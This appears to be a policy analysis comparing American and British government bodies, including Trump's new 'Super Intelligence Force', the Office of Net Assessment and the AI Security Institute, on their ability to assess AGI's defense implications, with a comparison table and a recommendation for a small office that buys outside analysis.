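On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

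The force therefore has the most powerful reader for its analysis of any American candidate body. Clayton can draw on all the intelligence agencies, and the force's job includes dealing with AI companies. But Trump's post did not give it the power to make companies share their models or data. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the government is not presenting the force as a conventional regulator.

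Its leaders have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counted from the announcement, which is one day after the steering committee's. Michael belongs to both groups, because the law puts the under secretary for research and engineering on the steering committee. He could make sure the two reports use the same evidence, but if they then agree, neither would independently confirm the other.

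Four months is long enough to collect what agencies already know, but probably too short for a new assessment of the next twenty years. The force also starts with a conclusion, since Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A net assessor would ask how much being first is worth, and whether the risks of racing are higher.

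### The older offices and their British counterparts

The restored Office of Net Assessment is the only American candidate whose traditional job is to compare the United States with its rivals over decades. But Hegseth dispersed its staff in 2025, its assessments used to take years, and it has no publicly known arrangement for testing unreleased models.

The National Intelligence Council has better access to secrets about China, and its analysts can write quickly. But it has lost its long-range team and doesn't assess American forces, and Gabbard's dismissals may have made the remaining analysts more cautious. Clayton could have the council analyse AGI without a new law, because it is part of his office and he leads the Super Intelligence Force.

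The AI Security Institute, one of two British bodies that divide the work, is part of the science ministry. It employs AI researchers and tests advanced models directly. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. Companies provide such access voluntarily. The institute can measure how well a model carries out a cyberattack, but it does not assess how a hundred such models would affect the military balance between NATO and Russia in 2045.

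Defence Futures and Force Design, which produces *Global Strategic Trends*, can ask that question, but it has no known access to unreleased models and publishes too rarely to keep up with AI.

| Body | Unreleased models and company data | Technical staff | Intelligence on rivals | Freedom to report bad news | Speed | Reader with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | None known | Unclear | Probably | Weaker since 2025 | Slow | Defense secretary, if interested |
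| National Intelligence Council | None known | Some, through the agencies | Strong | Weaker since 2025 | Fast on current issues | President and intelligence director |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Unclear | None of its own | Yes, through members | Doubtful, the services are members | Quarterly, ends in 2027 | Its own chairs |
| Proposed AGI cell | Partly, through staff exchanges | Strong on paper | Yes | Doubtful, its host promotes AI | Constant monitoring, yearly assessment | Technology officials and Congress |
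| Super Intelligence Force | Can ask companies | Unclear | Strong | Doubtful, its job is to keep the lead | One report in 120 days | President |
| Defence Futures and Force Design | None known | Unclear | Probably | Some, it publishes | Slow | Military headquarters |
| AI Security Institute | Yes, if companies agree | Strong | Not its job | Good on test results | Fast | Science ministers |

### An existing office, a new unit or outside institutes

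The best argument for using an existing long-range office is that AI would affect everything else it studies. An assessor who already understands submarines can ask how better AI would affect their ability to hide, and a specialist in Chinese industry can ask whether factories there would adopt it. The office also has no AI programme of its own to defend, and hiring the perhaps three or four AI specialists it would need is cheaper than starting a new organisation.

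The most likely failure is that the analysis would arrive too late. The AI specialists would have to wait for colleagues who are used to spending a year or more on a study, and the secretary would receive a careful report on models that companies had already replaced.

Founders of a new unit could design it for analysing AGI by hiring technical staff from the start, defining AGI in its charter, and writing a duty to reply into law, as Finland has done for its parliament's foresight work. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, Moolenaar proposed a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI and competition with China before Harrigan did, so the idea has had more than one sponsor in the House.

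A new unit would probably fail by taking on too much. Harrigan's amendment would give the chief digital and AI officer eight new duties as well as the cell, and then add research on countermeasures, advice on export controls and AI education for every general and admiral. Officials who missed a deadline for the education programme would soon be criticised, but they could neglect the study of 2046 for years before anyone complained. A unit with one task and a separate host would be safer, but Congress would have to avoid giving it more tasks.

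Outside institutes such as RAND and CNAS have done most of the public work on AGI and defense. They can hire researchers who don't want a government job, and institutes with funders besides the defense department can survive a hostile defense secretary. RAND also runs federally funded research centres, whose cleared staff can use classified material.

The most likely way for think tanks to fail is that officials ignore them, since no secretary has to answer their reports. Institutes that depend on Pentagon contracts also face the same pressures as the Office of Net Assessment's researchers, who had to please a client and could suddenly lose their contracts.

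A small existing office that buys some of its analysis from outside looks like the most practical arrangement. Its staff would choose the questions, hold the secret data and brief the secretary, while a testing institute measured the models. For the largest questions, the office could pay two outside teams to work separately from the same evidence. Two studies, each priced the same as Halper's most expensive contract, would cost about $823,000, or roughly 5 per cent of the Office of Net Assessment's former budget of $17 million a year. If the teams disagreed, the secretary would see how much the answer depended on the choice of team.

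Britain could try this sooner than the United States, because the AI Security Institute already has the testers and Defence Futures and Force Design has the long-range staff. Ministers would only need to lend a few people from one to the other and name someone in the Ministry of Defence who must respond to their findings. The institute would first have to agree with the companies on how much of its test data military analysts could see, since a company may agree to a safety test but object to helping with a defense assessment.
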